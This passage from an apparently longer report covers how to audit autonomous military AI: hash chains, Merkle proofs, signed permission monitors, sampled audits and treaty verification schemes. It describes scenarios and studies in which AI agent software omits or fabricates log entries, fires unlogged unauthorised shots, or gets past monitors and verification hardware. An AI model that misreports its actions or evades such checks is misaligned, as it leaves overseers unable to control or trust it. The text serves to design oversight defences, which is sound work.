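Sokolov acknowledges that attestation changes whom the auditor has to trust, since it relies on the chip's manufacturer and whoever supplies the approved values.

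### One entry among a million

To check a single entry against a hash chain, headquarters needs every entry after it, up to the hash it already holds. A *Merkle tree* makes this much cheaper. Suppose the vehicle has 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576:

1. It hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats this until, after 20 rounds, a single hash remains, called the *root*.
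4. It signs the root and sends it to headquarters.

Later, headquarters asks for the entry about request 417. The vehicle sends the entry and 20 hashes, one for the neighbour at each level of the tree. Headquarters hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbour's hash, hashes again and continues up the tree. If the final hash matches the root headquarters already has, the entry was in the record when the vehicle signed the root and hasn't changed since. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A log twice as long needs only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

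Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, designed a system of this type for devices with unreliable connections. A device sends the hash and time of each entry to a trusted notary, which builds one tree an hour and keeps about 8 KB of data from it. The notary can use this data to narrow down any later tampering to less than a second. A hundred nodes would use about 19 MB a day. Another device involved in an event can also get a receipt proving that the first one logged it. If the drone passes a target's position to the vehicle, the vehicle can keep the receipt in case the drone's log disappears.

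### Shots that nobody logged

Zhao uses the following argument to prove that no check of a log alone can establish that it is complete. Suppose the vehicle fires eight authorised shots and logs all of them. If it also fires a ninth without permission and its software doesn't log it, the log will be identical, including every hash, count and signature, because the software never sent the chip anything to sign about the ninth shot. In a preprint that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

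An auditor therefore needs a second record that the AI's software can't write. R3 already provides one for approvals, because the operator signs on a different machine. For shots, a sensor in the firing circuit or a count of the ammunition could provide one. If the vehicle leaves with 40 rounds and returns with 31 but has logged only eight shots, one round is unaccounted for. Either the vehicle fired a ninth shot or its loader ejected a faulty round. Under Zhao's approach, the claim about March stays undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would settle it, in this case perhaps data from a sensor on the barrel.

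Entries can also disappear without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a log that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. If such a loss happens before the software adds entries to the chain, the chain will still pass verification. Numbering the entries separately in each program would expose the gaps. The monitor should also save its entry before it closes the firing circuit. A crash between the two steps would leave an entry for a shot that was never fired, which is easier to investigate than an unrecorded shot.

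### Other limits of the record

If a missile destroys the vehicle, headquarters may still have the roots of its log, but it can't recover the entries from them. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof black box on board that stores every sensor reading and the aircraft's response to it. Someone would still have to find the box, and the enemy may find it first. The drone could keep copies of the vehicle's most important entries. If each entry takes 500 bytes, a thousand would take 500 KB.

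Losses also bias the audit, because the nodes in the heaviest fighting are the most likely to be destroyed. If a force loses five of its forty nodes and those five fired half the shots, a complete audit of the survivors covers 88% of the nodes but only half the shots.

A record can be genuine and still contain false information. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which describes signed receipts for the tools that AI agents use, notes that if a server falsely reports success, the receipt is false but its signature is valid. Similarly, a drone misled by false GPS signals will sign a record that gives the wrong position. Stored camera frames might reveal the error later, but only if someone compares them with a map.

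The record also does not show why a neural network chose one target over another. An auditor can try to rerun the model on the same input, but Sokolov points out that a model that picks its output partly at random may give a different answer, and that parallel processors can round differently even when the random numbers are saved. If the rerun works and again gives the launcher a score of 0.91, it confirms the calculation but does not explain it. The auditor can learn more by covering parts of the image. If the score falls sharply when the roof rack is hidden, the detector was probably responding to the rack, which a bus might also have.

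### Signed permissions in Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a way to connect each logged action to the person who allowed it. A person signs a permission that lists which tools an AI agent may use, with what limits, under what conditions and for how long. For each tool, the permission also states whether the agent may act alone, must ask a person or may not act at all.

The agent calls its tools through a monitor, and the tools accept connections only from that monitor. The monitor refuses any call that the permission doesn't cover. For each decision, it adds an entry to a hash chain, recording the call, the exact permission applied, the outcome and the result of every predicate. At intervals, it computes a Merkle root over a batch of entries and has an outside service timestamp the root.

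Permissions can include quotas, which could enforce R3's limit of one shot per authorisation. A person can also approve a blocked action afterwards, which adds an entry to the log without changing the original. This might settle the paperwork for a late payment, but later approval cannot make an unauthorised shot comply with R3.

Racioppi admits that whoever runs the system could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals between timestamps or a second signer. A node without a link can't get an outside timestamp, so if it is jammed for forty minutes, whoever runs it could suppress any entry made in that time.

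The paper, from August 2026, describes a system still under construction and commits to an evaluation plan. Racioppi intends to measure the delay per call, the resources needed to verify a million entries, how long people take to answer questions and how often they abandon them. The test most relevant to a battlefield node deliberately interrupts the software and counts the calls that have no entry, with a target of zero. Racioppi did not appear to have reported any results by early December.

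### Bringing the records home

Headquarters would like a copy of everything, but every transmission gives the enemy a bearing on the node. Koisser and Sadeghi add that sending complete logs to a server needs a constant, stable connection. On a slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second, with 500 bytes per entry, the choice looks like this:

| Sent to headquarters | Size | Time on air |
|---|---|---|
| Signed root | 96 bytes | 0.08 s |
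| One entry with its proof | 1,140 bytes | 0.95 s |
| One minute of video at 5 million bits a second | 37.5 MB | 8.7 hours |
| All 1,048,576 entries | 524 MB | 5 days |

A node that has to stay hidden might therefore send only a root during a mission and deliver the rest when it gets home. If headquarters wants to check sooner, it has to select entries, and the node shouldn't do the selecting. Headquarters can request every entry about the use of force and a random sample of the others. Because the node has already committed to the root, it can't correct an entry once it learns which ones headquarters wants. If 1% of the entries contain a verdict that doesn't follow from the inputs, a random sample of 300 will include at least one with a probability of

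1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample takes less than five minutes to send.

A captured log would help the enemy in other ways. From the verdicts, an analyst could work out the set distance around hospitals, the confidence at which the detector raises a flag, and the length of the lease, and therefore how long to jam. The node can encrypt its entries with a public key from headquarters, which lets it write them but not read them back. It still needs the current rules in readable form, so encryption protects the mission's history better than the rules themselves.

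Mandato replaces sensitive values with their hashes, which offers less protection than it seems to. The assigned area covers 200 km², or two million 10 m × 10 m squares. An enemy with the hash of a position can hash all two million on a laptop and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing it prevents this, as long as the enemy doesn't also get the random number.

Classification limits who may read the records. An image from a secret sensor can make a whole entry secret, including the time and the signature. Designers can reduce this problem by hashing each field separately and building the entry's hash from those hashes. The force can then show an ally the time, the target number and the signature, and share only the hash of the image. The ally can verify that nobody has altered the visible fields, but it can't judge whether the image showed a launcher.

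The central store is also a target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is valuable to steal because it may contain the whole task, intermediate reasoning and personal data. If the store held only roots, a thief would get almost nothing, but headquarters would lose the entries of every node that didn't return.

### Decisions too fast to reconstruct

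The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026) argues that logging has fallen behind the speed of military software. The article is mainly about satellites, but it applies to any system that allocates scarce resources in a crisis. The argument runs as follows:

1. Software now decides in milliseconds whose messages get through, who receives imagery and whose service slows down first, under rules written months earlier.
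2. These decisions look like technical settings, but together they can determine which military unit or hospital stays connected.
3. Logs usually record what the software did. They rarely record the alternatives it scored or the authority it acted under.
4. The decisions therefore take effect before any accountable person can reconstruct them, and sometimes nobody can do so afterwards either.

The vehicle could abort even when its own systems work correctly. Suppose a commercial satellite company's software gives the vehicle's link a low priority, so the human operator's approval arrives after 31 seconds. The vehicle aborts at 30 seconds, and its own log contains only a missed deadline. To find the cause, the auditor also needs the satellite company's record.

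The article recommends building in logging from the start. The system would save what it observed and its confidence, the available options and their scores, and the model version in use. The Pentagon could require this in contracts now and test it before accepting a system. The article also recommends agreeing priorities with satellite companies in peacetime, including compensation for lost revenue, and naming an official who can override an allocation in an emergency. There is some urgency, according to the article, because the Pentagon is writing requirements this year for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, whose space-based interceptors are due for a demonstration in 2028.

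Logging by design deals with the third premise and much of the fourth. An auditor could find out whether the satellite company kept its promises, and whether the software chose badly or had bad information. Speed is still a problem, however. A system that makes 1,000 allocations a second makes 600,000 in ten minutes. A person who spent a minute on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Another program can check whether each allocation followed a written priority rule and pass the exceptions to a person. With a learned model, it can only check whether the recorded scores led to the recorded choice, so the claim that the fix needs no research is too optimistic for such models. In either case the audit happens after the allocations have taken effect, so any limit that must hold during the crisis has to be in the rules beforehand.

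The article contrasts the Pentagon with Europe, where it says logging duties for high-risk AI took effect on 2 August 2026. That date is no longer correct. According to Zhao, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for others. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Proof for allies and rivals

An auditor is in a weak position if they report to the commander under investigation or rely on that commander's computers. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes a similar point about Amazon's log service, which protects its records but requires users to trust Amazon. This arrangement fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An ally whose soldiers died in a strike, or a rival that suspects a treaty violation, would want evidence that doesn't require trusting the force involved.

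Arms control has usually relied on physical measurements to verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. A drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Fujimoto and Benz see no test for AI comparable to the neutron measurement, and say that methods for interpreting neural networks aren't yet conclusive enough to serve as one.

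Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concluded that verifying the absence of an autonomous mode in software was "virtually impossible". They proposed checking afterwards that a person had controlled a particular attack. The records would stay with the state that used the weapon:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, codes identifying the operator and the commander, and a video that includes the operator's hands.
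2. A sealed device on the console hashes this record and adds the time of the command. They call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time, together with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console's box sends its hash and time to the weapon's box, to show that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about tactics.
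6. If another state has good grounds for suspicion, the organisation asks for the full record and checks it against the hash.

For the vehicle, the console's time would be second 22 and the weapon's would be second 25, so the command came first. A state couldn't invent a record later, because the hash wouldn't match. It could refuse to hand over the real record or claim to have lost it, but the hash would prove that the record had existed. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expects this, combined with inspections and ordinary intelligence, to deter cheating.

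The scheme fits disconnected nodes less well. If jamming starts just after the authorisation arrives, the console's hash may never reach the weapon, and a shot that complied with R3 will look suspicious until the state opens its records. The scheme also can't detect weapons that a state never registered. A state could satisfy it by having soldiers press the button whenever the AI recommends a target, because the video would show soldiers operating the controls but not whether anyone had made a decision. Gubrud and Altmann presented the proposal as a sketch of initial thinking.

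A later idea is to have the hardware itself prove that a rule was followed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sees everything going in and out. The second processor could verify statements about how the chip is used, or block uses that break a rule. If someone tries to open the case, the second processor erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything.

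The design is mainly for data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states might also use it to prove that their drones require a human in the loop, but call military applications "still quite speculative". They leave open how to turn a treaty's terms into rules that a processor can check, and how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip once a war begins. If a device only verifies compliance, a state can also stop verifying at any moment. A device that enforces the rule would keep working, but few armed forces would want one in their weapons if a rival had helped to design it.

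Rivals would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every 1,000 devices, chosen at random. If a state included 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10%.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine six ways to verify rules on AI, though only for sites with thousands of chips. They judge that it will be possible to circumvent the methods based on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation and may be easier to apply to weapons. A soldier whose job is to press the button whenever the AI prompts them could report this to an inspector. Baker and colleagues caution that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many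 people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
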